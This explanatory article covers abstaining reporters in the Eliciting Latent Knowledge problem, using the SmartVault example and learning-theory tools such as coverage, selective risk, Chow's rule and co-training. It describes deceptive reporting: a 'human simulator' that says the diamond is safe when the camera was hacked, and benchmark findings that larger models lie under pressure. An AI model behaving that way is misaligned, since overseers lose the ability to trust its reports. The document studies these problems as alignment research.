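# Reporters That Answer Truthfully or Abstain: What Learning Theory Guarantees

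## What an abstaining reporter is and how it is measured

An abstaining reporter is a machine-learning model that answers questions about what another AI system knows and may respond "I don't know." The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because a system may hold information that its users need but cannot see. Guarantees about these reporters come from learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from examples. Work on programs that may decline to answer a question goes back to the 1950s.

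### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room). People cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system does it for them. The core of the system is the predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches many action sequences for one that this second model would score highly.

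The predicted footage can look perfect even when the diamond is gone. A sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the theft. But the predictor could hardly forecast those images correctly unless its internal computation accounted for the tampering, and in this sense it "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues use the word fairly strictly. For them, the clearest case of a model that knows its answer is wrong is one that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen. They also set aside borderline cases and keep to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

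The reporter is a second output, or "head", attached to the predictor. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, but it produces answers to questions instead of video. Training it requires questions with known answers, and people can supply those only where they can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues therefore begin by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious to a viewer, and having people label those cases, which make up the easy set. The researchers hope that a reporter trained on the easy set will also answer correctly about plans too complicated for anyone to follow.

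### Direct translator and human simulator

At least two very different reporters would get a perfect score in such training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from that picture, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion.

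The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a post on a contest for ELK solutions, compares the answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in two worlds that look identical on camera.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | No |

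Another example from the same post shows how abruptly the two reporters' answers can diverge. A robber puts a screen in front of the camera, playing a film of the room with the diamond in it, and does this faster with every attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. In the first nine attempts, a viewer can see the trick, and both reporters answer that the diamond is gone. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, and the human simulator switches to answering that the diamond is there, although almost nothing about the robbery has changed.

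The two reporters give the same answers on the easy set, so labels from that set cannot be used to tell them apart. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the broader term "evaluation simulator" for a system that reproduces the verdicts of whatever process graded it, human or otherwise. The original pair of terms is still used, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training models under varying strengths of oversight.

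### Why settle for "I don't know"

The ideal reporter would be a direct translator that answers every question. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to train one, and for each they found a conceivable case in which the training would produce a bad reporter.

A reporter that may abstain has to be right only about the questions it answers, which is enough for many purposes. The vault's operator has many candidate plans and needs only one good one, so the operator can discard every plan on which the reporter abstains and carry out one for which it answers that the diamond will still be there. Discarding a plan usually does little harm, but acting on a wrong "yes" loses the diamond. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the same advantage in medical diagnosis and other fields where users can accept partial answers or need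 a lower error rate than any ordinary classifier can reach. Abstentions can also guide data collection. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on predicting human answers, proposes withholding predictions wherever they would be unreliable and gathering training data there.

But the reporter must abstain on the right cases. A human simulator can also abstain, by returning "I don't know" wherever a person would be unsure. This gives no protection against a well-hidden theft, because a person watching the hacked camera sees the diamond on the screen and isn't unsure. Useful abstention in the vault has to depend on something other than human uncertainty, such as the predictor's internal state or how far the case is from the easy set.

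*Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer and distinguishes three grounds for it: the question has no good answer, the model lacks confidence in its own answer, or a reply would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. A reporter's "I don't know" rests on the first two grounds, while a refusal to explain lock-picking rests on the third, even if the wording is similar. The survey also describes partial abstention, in which a model declines to answer but then offers a guess. The cautious convention is to count such a reply from a reporter as an answer, since the operator may act on the guess.

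### Truth and honesty

The phrase "answers truthfully" can mean two things. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. In their example, a weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so it has to infer whether the sun shone. If the readings point to sun but the day was overcast, "sunny" is an honest answer but a false one. Similarly, the direct translator reports what the predictor's state implies, so if the predictor does not predict a theft that occurs, the translator's answer that nothing was stolen is honest but false.

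Friedl and colleagues note that honesty is always attainable, but truthfulness may be too much to require, because a system may not know everything about its environment. If a reporter is allowed to abstain, it can be truthful in every answer it gives even with little knowledge, provided it gives few answers. Honesty in the sense of giving a best guess is then too loose a standard. The best guess is "yes" whether the predictor puts the probability at 51 per cent or 99.9 per cent, but a careful reporter would treat those cases differently.

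Measurements on language models suggest that the distinction matters. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first gave each model a prompt that raised some fact and offered a reason to lie about it, then asked about the same fact repeatedly in neutral terms to find out what the model believed. It measured honesty by whether the statement under pressure matched the belief, and accuracy by whether the belief matched the facts, so a developer who reports rising accuracy has given no evidence about honesty. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the correlations may not hold for later ones.

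Checking honesty requires some way to tell what the system believes. Where researchers have none, honesty is operationally undefined, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Learning theory mostly avoids this difficulty by comparing the system's answers with the truth. A label is the true answer to a question, and an error is an answer that differs from the label. The error rate therefore measures truthfulness only if the labels are correct. If they come from people who can be fooled, a low error rate shows agreement with those people, which a human simulator is very good at achieving.

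### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk measure an abstaining reporter's performance. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those questions.

Suppose a reporter receives 1,000 questions, answers 600 of them and gets 6 wrong:

- coverage = 600 / 1,000 = 60 per cent;
- selective risk = 6 / 600 = 1 per cent.

Dividing the 6 errors by all 1,000 questions gives the rate of wrong answers per question asked, 0.6 per cent. This rate is valid, but a user who has just received an answer needs the error rate among answered questions, which is 1 per cent.

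El-Yaniv and Wiener give the general form. They write an abstaining classifier as a pair (f, g). For a question x, f(x) is the proposed answer and g(x), a number between 0 and 1, is the probability that the system releases it. With X for a question drawn at random, Y for its true answer, E for the average over the distribution of questions, and ℓ for the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

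- coverage = E[g(X)];
- selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)].

The loss can weight some errors more heavily than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines selective risk as the expected misclassification loss on accepted predictions. The vault's owner may well assign a loss of 1 to a false "yes" and only 0.1 to a false "no". If 4 of the 6 errors were false "yes" answers and 2 were false "no" answers, the selective risk would be 4.2 / 600, or 0.7 per cent.

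Both numbers depend on the distribution of questions as well as on the reporter. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions concerned simple plans, and the reporter answered all of them correctly. The other 500 concerned complicated plans, and the reporter answered 100 of these and made all 6 of its errors there. On complicated plans alone, its coverage is 20 per cent and its selective risk is 6 per cent. Even if the distribution stays fixed, the figures from one batch of 1,000 questions are estimates, and another batch would give slightly different ones.

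A low selective risk also means little without the coverage beside it, because a reporter can avoid every error by never answering.

### The vocabulary of learning theory

Counting errors on past questions is simple, but a guarantee about future ones needs assumptions about the true rule that links questions to answers and about where the questions come from. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives a small example that illustrates most of the terms. A bar has a fixed set of patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner does not know who the instigator and peacemaker are, and wants to predict from the list of those present whether there will be a fight.

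The hypothesis class is the set of rules that the learner assumes contains the true rule. Here it contains one rule for each possible pairing of instigator and peacemaker, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 rules for a bar with five patrons.

The version space is the set of rules in the class that fit every label seen so far. Suppose a fight breaks out on a night when only Ann and Bob come. The instigator must be Ann or Bob, and the peacemaker must be one of the three who stayed at home, which leaves 6 of the 20 rules. All 6 predict peace if only Carl and Dora come. Their predictions differ for a night with Ann, Bob and Carl, since Carl may be the peacemaker.

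A setting is realizable if some rule in the class is always right, as when the bar has one instigator and one peacemaker. It is agnostic if there may be no such rule. For example, if fights also depend on the football results, each of the 20 rules will be wrong on some nights. For a reporter, realizability means that some rule in the class always gives the true answer from the predictor's internal state. This is a strong assumption. If the class contains only simple rules, such as those that compare a weighted sum of the predictor's internal values with a threshold, none of them may always give the true answer.

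Questions can be independent draws from a fixed distribution, as when an auditor picks 1,000 plans at random from the vault's records. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume this of their training sample. Questions can also be chosen adversarially, as when someone who knows the reporter's weak spots picks each question to cause an error. Li and colleagues allow for such choices because in some applications the learner's own behaviour affects, in complicated ways, which inputs it meets next. The vault is somewhat similar. Nobody there tries to fool the reporter, but the system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good, and this search can turn up camera tampering far more often than random picking would. A guarantee proved for random plans therefore does not automatically cover the plans that the search selects.

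Two Greek letters appear in nearly all the results. The letter δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, for example because the training sample was unrepresentative. If δ = 0.05, this happens at most one time in twenty. The letter ε is the shortfall permitted when the guarantee holds, and its meaning varies between papers. In Li and colleagues' work, it is how far a numerical answer may lie from the truth. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988), it is the share of cases on which the program may say "I don't know".

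### Where the theory comes from

In 1957, Chow studied classifiers that may reject an input. His later paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rule for rejection and relates the probability of error to the probability of rejection. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that Chow's work assumes the underlying distributions are fully known. Rivest and Sloan asked in 1988 for a program that learns from examples, never gives a wrong "yes" or "no", and rarely says "I don't know". In their tax example, such a program might decline to say whether an underage great-great-great-granddaughter is a dependent when all the generations between have died. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning in 2008, in which questions arrive one at a time, every answer must be accurate and the number of abstentions is limited. They were motivated by reinforcement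 learning, where an agent that trusts a wrong estimate of how good a route is may take a worse route forever. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener returned to learning from a fixed training sample and asked how much coverage a learner can keep at a given level of risk, including zero. Christiano and colleagues introduced the predictor and the reporter in 2021, in what is known as the ELK report, and asked how a reporter trained on easy cases will answer hard ones.

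## Stating a requirement that constant abstention cannot meet

The obvious first requirement for a reporter that can abstain is that it never say anything false. A reporter that always abstains meets this requirement, and its selective risk is undefined because it is 0 errors divided by 0 answers.

Requiring correct answers on the training cases as well changes little. Suppose people have labelled 10,000 SmartVault cases. A program can store them in a table, return the stored label when a question exactly matches an entry, and abstain otherwise. It gets every training case right and never gives a false answer. But if the vault has 500 on/off actuators, there are 2^500 possible settings, so a new plan will almost never match an entry. A more elaborate program passes every question from the easy set to a person and abstains on the rest. It covers the whole easy set, but the operator could have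 asked the person directly. Any scoring scheme that penalises only errors will give both programs a perfect score.

### Safety and generalization

In 2022, three alignment researchers responding to Christiano and colleagues proposed a definition that excludes all of these programs. They call a method that satisfies it an automated ontology identifier. An ontology here is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. Ontology identification means finding whatever inside the predictor corresponds to a human concept, such as the diamond being in the vault.

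The definition uses the following terms, with the letter T added here for convenience:

- C is a set of cases in which a question has an objective answer, YES or NO. T is the part of C where the true answer is YES.
- B, the reporter's decision boundary, is the set of cases in which the reporter answers YES. It answers NO everywhere else.
- E is the easy set. People can answer every case in E perfectly, draw samples from it, and tell whether a given case belongs to it.
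- Safety: the reporter never answers YES when the truth is NO, so B lies entirely within T. Such a reporter is conservative.
- Generalization: the reporter answers YES in at least one case outside E. Such a reporter is helpful relative to E.

A reporter that always answers NO has an empty B, so it is conservative but not helpful. The lookup table and the program that consults a person answer YES only inside the easy set E, so they also fail the generalization requirement. A reporter that meets both requirements must correctly answer YES in at least one case outside E.

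No method can extract an answer from a predictor that computes nothing relevant to it, so the definition also includes a condition on the predictor. Running the predictor produces a trace Z, a record of all its intermediate values. The predictor does useful computation relative to E if some simple function of Z yields a decision boundary that is both conservative and helpful. In the vault, E might contain the plans that use a single actuator, and the function might check whether two particular neurons are active at the end of the forecast. The proposers' other example is a model that translates Hungarian essays into English, where the question is whether an essay is about astrology. The easy set contains essays in a child's vocabulary, and the function might check one neuron that responds to astrology.

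An automated ontology identifier receives a predictor that does useful computation relative to E, along with error-free labelled cases from E, and must return a reporter that is conservative and helpful. The proposal does not define which functions count as "simple". If very complicated functions count, suitable predictors probably exist, but finding the right function may be infeasible. If only very small functions count, finding one is easier, but the limit may exclude the direct translator, which might have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor.

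This definition uses NO as the abstention. A conservative reporter may answer NO when the truth is YES, so an operator who hears NO cannot tell whether the diamond is gone or the reporter failed to recognise that it was there. This is harmless if the operator discards every plan without a YES, but it is a serious defect for an owner deciding whether to call the police. One remedy is to train another conservative reporter on the opposite question and combine the two.

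| "Is the diamond in the vault?" | "Is the diamond gone?" | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| YES | NO | Yes |
| NO | YES | No |
| NO | NO | I don't know |
| YES | YES | At least one reporter is not conservative |

*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) studies learners that answer either "positive" or "don't know". It points out that fewer classes of rules are learnable if the learner must also be certain about negatives, as Rivest and Sloan require.

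### A single extra case

The generalization requirement is very weak, since one extra case satisfies it. A commenter on the proposal gave an example. Suppose the easy set for the astrology question consists of simple essays shorter than 100,000 characters. Adding a blank space to the end of a 99,999-character essay puts it outside this set. A program that deletes a trailing space and then runs the original classifier will judge this essay correctly, so it is helpful relative to E even though it has learned nothing about astrology.

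The trick can be repeated indefinitely. A program that deletes two trailing spaces handles slightly longer essays, and one that deletes three handles longer ones still. Each step adds new cases, and every YES is true. Similarly, if the easy set for the vault contains only plans that use one actuator, a reporter can cover more plans by recognising those that command the other actuators to do nothing.

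The important quantity is how often the extra cases occur among the questions that users ask. Counting the cases does not solve the problem, because there are infinitely many padded essays. If one long essay in 10,000 is a short essay followed by spaces, the program covers at most 0.01 per cent of long essays.

### From one case to all of them

The proposers had a different concern. They chose a weak requirement deliberately, so as to show that even this much generalization, combined with perfect safety, leads somewhere implausible. Their argument repeats the method on its own output:

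1. Start with the easy set E₀ and the boundary B₀, which contains the true YES cases in E₀. People can label these.
2. Find a predictor that does useful computation relative to E₀, and use the identifier to obtain a reporter with boundary B₁. This boundary contains at least one case outside E₀.
3. Combine the boundaries, answering YES whenever either reporter does. B₀ and B₁ both lie within T, so their union does too, and the combined reporter is still conservative.
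4. Label the new cases YES and add them to the easy set, giving E₁ = E₀ ∪ B₁. Membership of E₁ is still recognisable, because anyone can run the reporter and see whether it answers YES.
5. Draw training data from E₁, find a predictor that does useful computation relative to it, and repeat.

The later predictors can be very different from the original one. Developers could add sensors, or train a model to predict the bottom half of each video frame from the top half, hoping that a different task produces different knowledge.

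A fixed point of this process is a boundary that another round would leave unchanged. The proposers claim that if a predictor doing useful computation can always be found, whatever the current easy set, then the reporter at a fixed point answers every case correctly. They exclude the case where the easy set E already equals C, since nothing then remains to generalize to. This exception is slightly too narrow, and must apply as soon as E contains T. The rounds add only cases whose true answer is YES, so a hard case whose true answer is NO never enters E. Once E contains T, no conservative reporter can find another YES, even though E is still smaller than C.

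With that correction, the proof is short. The process stops making progress only when no predictor does useful computation relative to the current easy set, which by assumption happens only when that set contains all of T. The combined boundary then contains every true YES, and safety keeps every true NO outside it, so both kinds of answer are correct.

The proposers find this result suspicious because it implies that a finite set of labels from ordinary situations would determine how to apply a concept in situations that nobody has yet understood. They argue that people extend their concepts according to their purposes. At a paragliding event, for example, the organisers had divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed when an experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. They could have extended their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their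 goals. The labels in the vault contain only facts about diamonds and cameras, so if the identifier extends the concept correctly to every strange case, it must have obtained information about human purposes from somewhere else. The proposers add that stopping at the right point needs the same information, since it means recognising when a person would want to revise the concept.

They conclude that such an identifier is probably impossible, though they found no formal contradiction and present the work as early-stage. Even if they are right, ordinary statistical learning would still be possible, though it gives no perfect safety guarantee, and people could still work out the meaning of a predictor's internal values piece by piece.

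### Objections to the argument

The fixed-point claim applies only once the process has stopped, and the definition doesn't guarantee that it will stop. In the essay example, the successive programs approach one that deletes any number of trailing spaces, which is far from a complete astrology detector and may still be open to improvement. The proposers accepted this objection and suggested that a better requirement might guarantee a percentage of the remaining cases. Even a process that stops could take too long. With 500 on-off actuators and half of the settings safe, adding one setting at a time would take about 2^499 rounds, while one estimate in the discussion is that the universe could have performed about 2^399 operations since the big bang. The proposers replied that a method that works in principle would be strange enough, but the essay example shows that the one-case requirement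 doesn't guarantee even that.

A deeper objection is that relabelling creates no information. Suppose two possible worlds have identical easy sets and identical labels but opposite answers to some hard case. No method that has only the labels can distinguish the worlds, so a conservative reporter must withhold its YES in both. More rounds cannot help, because the new labels follow from the original data and the method's existing assumptions. The proposers replied that this reasoning seems to rule out all statistical learning, since labelled photographs of cats and dogs also fit countless odd rules. They added that the rounds might be steps in a long calculation of what the original data already implied.

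Both sides are partly right, and assumptions about the true rule reconcile them. In the bar example of Li and colleagues, a learner could predict from one fight that a night nobody had observed would be peaceful, and it could abstain when the rules that fit the observations disagreed. A learner can therefore extrapolate with a guarantee, and know when to abstain, without a separate source of information about human purposes, provided that the hypothesis class contains the right rule.

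Friedl and colleagues prove a related result for behaviour-based training. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training cases but would make some on other cases, and the training method does not favour any one of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. The method may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and it applies only to such methods. Allowing abstention does not by itself remove the difficulty, since a human simulator can abstain too.

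The most vulnerable premise in the iteration is that a useful predictor exists for every larger easy set. The proposers required useful computation to make the identifier's task fair, since the predictor might otherwise be a giant lookup table with nothing in it to identify. This is a modest condition for one easy set, but as a commenter pointed out, requiring it for every easy set the process might reach comes close to assuming the conclusion. An identifier could work as defined and still stop after three rounds because no available predictor computes anything that would settle a fourth. The proposers think such a limit would be surprising, but they offer no proof. The strange conclusion is therefore at most evidence against having both an identifier and an endless supply of useful predictors.

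### Ambiguous cases and accumulated errors

Another objection concerns which cases belong in C. The proposers first restrict C to cases with an objective answer, but much of their unease comes from cases where the question's meaning is unsettled. If C excludes those, the reporter never has to extend a concept as the organisers did with the foreign pilot. Alignment Research Center similarly says ELK aims for honest answers to straightforward questions whose right answer is unambiguous and known by the model. According to the questions and answers under *ARC's first technical report*, even strange worlds don't call for further deliberation about the diamond, and the intended answer is roughly the one a person would give if the sensors were working properly.

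The proposers replied with an example of a simple change that would harm a dog but not a diamond. Suppose a surgical robot rearranges a dog's body into its exact mirror image. All its organs look healthy, but it can no longer digest any food on Earth, because many biological molecules have a left- or right-handed form. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. A reporter that treats mirroring as harmless, like moving or rotating an object, would call the dog healthy. Recognising the difference seems to require knowing what people value in a dog.

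Abstention weakens this reply, though it means the reporter answers fewer questions. A reporter could abstain on every mirror-image object, including diamonds, and a planner would then choose an ordinary plan that leaves the diamond unchanged. The reporter doesn't have to distinguish which changes matter if it can detect that a change is unusual. But the proposers are right that a rule against mirroring would cover only mirroring, and that a developer would need a general way to detect cases unlike the training data.

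The most important practical objection is that errors accumulate. The argument depends on perfect safety because each round treats the previous round's answers as true labels. If each round independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a false YES, the chance that 1,000 rounds introduce none is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. A commenter gave a harsher example with 20 on-off actuators, about half a million safe settings, one new setting per round, and an error rate of 1 in 1,024. The chance of labelling all the safe settings correctly is about 10⁻²²³.

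A false label also affects later training. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the human labellers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result, that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern an agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. In the relabelling process, earlier reporters act as the evaluator, so later reporters would learn to reproduce their systematic errors.

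The proposers suggested requiring several reporters to agree before accepting a YES. If three reporters each give a false YES in 1 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, all three will do so in only one case in a million. However, reporters trained on the same labels may make the same errors, and if they all fail on the same 1 per cent of cases, requiring agreement does not reduce the rate of false YES answers. The proposers recommended giving each reporter a different sensor, such as a camera, a microphone or a laser scanner. This should reduce the overlap, but nobody in the exchange showed how to prove that the errors would be independent. Requiring agreement also lowers coverage, since a single abstention blocks an answer.

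### When repeated relabelling works

Balcan and colleagues prove that a similar process, co-training, can succeed under stated conditions. In co-training, every example has two descriptions, or views. A web page, for instance, has its own text and the text of the links that point to it. A classifier that uses link text may learn that the words "my advisor" usually lead to a faculty member's home page. It can then label pages to train a second classifier that uses page text, and the second classifier can label more pages to train the first.

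Their proof assumes that each view alone is enough to determine the right answer, and that the learners are never confident and wrong. A learner can avoid confident errors if, for example, the positive cases fill a rectangle whose sides are parallel to the axes. It draws the smallest such rectangle around the positive examples seen so far, then answers "positive" inside it and "don't know" outside it.

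The remaining assumption, called expansion, prevents the process from advancing one trivial case at a time. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of positive examples on which the two classifiers are confident. The data are ε-expanding if, for every such pair of sets,

Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)].

Here ε is the rate of expansion, and the probabilities refer to positive examples. The examples on which exactly one classifier is confident are those from which the other can learn. While the region where both are confident is smaller than the region where neither is, the shared region grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε/2 per round. With ε = 0.2 it grows by at least 10 per cent and doubles within eight rounds. To reach a final error rate of ε_fin, starting from classifiers that cover a share ρ of the examples between them, the number of rounds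 is of the order of

(1/ε) · log(1/ε_fin) + 1/(ε · ρ).

This result shows that, at least in this setting, the extra information the proposers asked about comes from unlabelled examples and assumptions about the learners. The examples show which descriptions occur together, and the assumptions turn that pattern into reliable labels, even if the first labels are few and narrow. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends an older co-training bound, which required the two views to be independent given the label. The extended bound allows dependent views, poor expansion of small sets, and classifiers that are not perfectly robust.

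The vault fits these conditions poorly. If one view is the camera and the other is a floor sensor, a plan that hacks the camera makes the camera view give the wrong answer. The assumption that each view is sufficient therefore fails in the cases the reporter is meant to catch.

Balcan and colleagues also estimate what happens when the views disagree on a share η of the examples. In the early rounds, each time coverage of the positives doubles, the share of negatives wrongly labelled positive also doubles, then grows by a further η times the previous coverage. The ratio of this share to coverage therefore rises by η/2 with each doubling. If η is 1 per cent, ten doublings multiply coverage by about 1,000 and bring the ratio to 5 per cent. Once most positives are covered, coverage can grow little further, but the wrongly labelled share keeps growing and accuracy collapses.

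They simulated this with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, at noise rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent. In each case overall accuracy rose and then fell, peaking roughly where they had calculated it would. Repeated relabelling can therefore help with imperfect labels if the developer stops early enough. The simulations used artificial data, and finding the stopping point in practice would require some labels known to be correct.

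### Stronger requirements compared

A more demanding generalization requirement could make the reporter answer a fixed share of the cases outside the easy set, measured under a probability distribution that weights each kind of case. If the distribution is based on the essays that people submit, stripping spaces adds almost nothing to the share answered. If the reporter can only confirm a YES, the required share can be set too high. For example, if just 5 per cent of complicated plans keep the diamond safe, a requirement to answer YES on 10 per cent of such plans would force the reporter to lie. The requirement should then apply to a share of the cases where YES is true, or count both YES and NO answers.

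Coverage is easy to estimate because it depends only on whether the reporter answered, so the tester does not need to know the correct answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 random questions are enough to estimate coverage to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating the share of true YES cases is much harder, because the tester must know which cases those are.

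Guaranteeing a fixed share in every round would also bring back the iteration argument in a stronger form. If each round settled 10 per cent of the cases still open, less than 1 per cent would remain after 44 rounds. A requirement for one named easy set and one measure avoids this because it does not apply to an enlarged easy set. A developer who needs 60 per cent coverage can require exactly that and has no reason to demand a method that works from every starting point.

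A reporter can still meet an overall floor by concentrating on the easiest questions. The reporter in the earlier example with 1,000 questions would pass an overall floor of 50 per cent even though it answers only 20 per cent of questions about complicated plans, where the operator most needs help. A separate floor for each kind of case prevents this. With 20 kinds, the tester needs 1,337 questions of each kind, or 26,740 in total, to keep the same precision and have 95 per cent confidence in all the estimates together. Someone must also define the kinds in advance, so a form of tampering that nobody has imagined will have no floor of its own. If the predictor lacks the information to answer one kind of question, the reporter can meet that floor only by guessing.

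Coverage relative to what the predictor knows is the share of questions the reporter answers among those whose answer the predictor knows, so it does not penalise a reporter for abstaining when the predictor does not know the answer. This measure comes closest to the aim of ELK, and it exposes a reporter that abstains on hidden thefts while the predictor's forecasts depend on them. Useful computation suggests one way to make the standard precise, which is to combine the YES answers of every simple function of the trace that never gives a false YES. The combination is still conservative, and no conservative reporter of this kind could achieve more by combining simple functions.

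This requirement is correspondingly hard to verify. A tester would need the true answers to all the hard cases to calculate that maximum, and finding out what the predictor knows by other means would require much of what the reporter was supposed to provide. Tests on specially built models are a partial substitute. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on models with hidden knowledge, where researchers could check how much of it a method recovers. Good results there would not show that the method works on a predictor whose knowledge arose in ordinary training.

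| Requirement | Exploit it closes | Exploit or problem that remains | What verification needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct YES outside the easy set | Constant abstention; memorising | A trivial extension, such as deleting a space | One outside case with a known answer |
| A fixed share of outside cases under a stated measure | Trivial extensions that are rare in use | Answering only the easiest kinds | Random questions, without labels if all answers count |
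| A floor for each kind of case | Neglect of difficult kinds | Unlisted kinds; guessing where the predictor knows nothing | A list of kinds and a sample of each |
| A share of what the predictor knows | Abstention on knowledge the predictor has | Disputes over what counts as knowing | Independent evidence of the predictor's knowledge |

None of these requirements replaces the safety requirement, because a program that answers at random has full coverage. For the vault, a specification might allow at most 1 false YES in 1,000 on the plans that the search proposes, and require answers to at least 30 per cent of questions about each named kind of plan. It could also require the reporter to reveal at least 80 per cent of thefts in test vaults where engineers have given the predictor knowledge of the theft. These figures are illustrative. The owner cannot choose them independently, because a stricter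 limit on false answers usually means the reporter can answer fewer questions.

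## Choosing how many answers to give up for accuracy

How many answers an owner should give up depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error, and on how well the reporter's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, a right answer a loss of 0 and an abstention a loss of c. Let p be the probability that the reporter's best answer to a given question is right. The expected loss is then 1 − p for answering and c for abstaining. To minimize expected loss, the reporter should follow Chow's rule and answer only when 1 − p is at most c, or equivalently when p is at least 1 − c.

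If discarding a plan is a tenth as bad as acting on a wrong answer, then c = 0.1 and the reporter answers when it is at least 90 per cent likely to be right. With c = 0.01, the threshold is 99 per cent. When p = 0.95, answering has an expected loss of 0.05, which is half the loss from abstaining if c = 0.1 and five times that loss if c = 0.01. The best guess on a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time, so a reporter with c above 0.5 never abstains.

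The rule also limits the selective risk to at most c, because the reporter answers a question only when the probability of error is at most c. The risk will usually be lower, because many questions are clear-cut.

The thresholds change when the two kinds of error have different penalties. Take the earlier penalties of 1 for a false "yes" and 0.1 for a false "no", and let q be the probability that the diamond is still in the vault. The expected penalty is 1 − q for answering "yes" and 0.1 × q for answering "no". If the penalty for abstaining is c = 0.01, the reporter answers "yes" when q is at least 0.99, answers "no" when q is at most 0.1, and abstains in between. If c = 0.1, it never needs to abstain, because the expected penalty for "no" is at most 0.1 even when the diamond is certainly there.

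All of this assumes that p is known. In practice the reporter has only a confidence score, which may be wrong. A reporter is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, for example 99 per cent of the time when it is 99 per cent confident. If only 95 per cent of those answers are right and the owner set c = 0.01, each one has an expected loss five times that of abstaining. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) therefore trains a model to abstain when its confidence is unreliable. In the paper's example, a patient has a 30 per cent risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, but the doctor needs to know the risk. On the paper's image and lung-cancer tasks, this approach cut calibration error among the cases the model answered by 18 to 25 per cent compared with typical confidence-based selection.

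### Three ways to pose the choice

An owner who cannot put a price on an abstention can fix something else. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Průša and Voráček compare three formulations:

- The cost-based model is Chow's. The owner sets a cost per abstention, and the designer minimises the total expected cost.
- In the bounded-improvement model, the owner sets a limit on selective risk, and the designer maximises coverage.
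- In the bounded-coverage model, the owner sets a minimum coverage, and the designer minimises selective risk.

One form of strategy is provably optimal for all three models. For each question, the reporter picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. It releases that answer if the expected loss is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. It may have to answer a random fraction of the questions exactly at the threshold. Only the threshold and this fraction differ between the models.

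An example shows how much the owner's choice still matters. Suppose half of all questions are clear, and the reporter never gets them wrong. Another 30 per cent are moderate, and it gets 4 per cent of those wrong. The remaining 20 per cent are hard, and it gets 30 per cent of those wrong.

| What the owner fixes | What the best reporter answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abstention costs 0.05 | Clear and moderate questions | 80% | 1.5% |
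| Selective risk of at most 2% | The same, plus 1 in 14 hard questions | 81.4% | 2% |
| Coverage of at least 90% | The same, plus half the hard questions | 90% | 4.7% |

An error limit constrains only the average, so an individual answer can be much less reliable. The clear and moderate questions have an error rate of only 1.5 per cent, so under the 2 per cent limit the best strategy is to answer hard questions too until the overall rate reaches 2 per cent, although nearly a third of those answers are wrong. A developer can exploit this by adding trivial questions to the test. If the number of questions doubles and all the new ones are clear, the reporter can answer 3 in 7 of the hard questions, six times as many as before, and still meet the limit. Chow's rule avoids the problem because it applies to each question separately.

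The cost-based model therefore suits a reporter when the harm from an error can be compared with the harm from an abstention, as with a lost diamond and an hour's delay. Franc and his co-authors note that an abstention cost is hard to set when the two harms are measured in different units, as they would be if a wrong answer could injure someone. An error limit is then easier to state, provided the owner also fixes the mix of questions.

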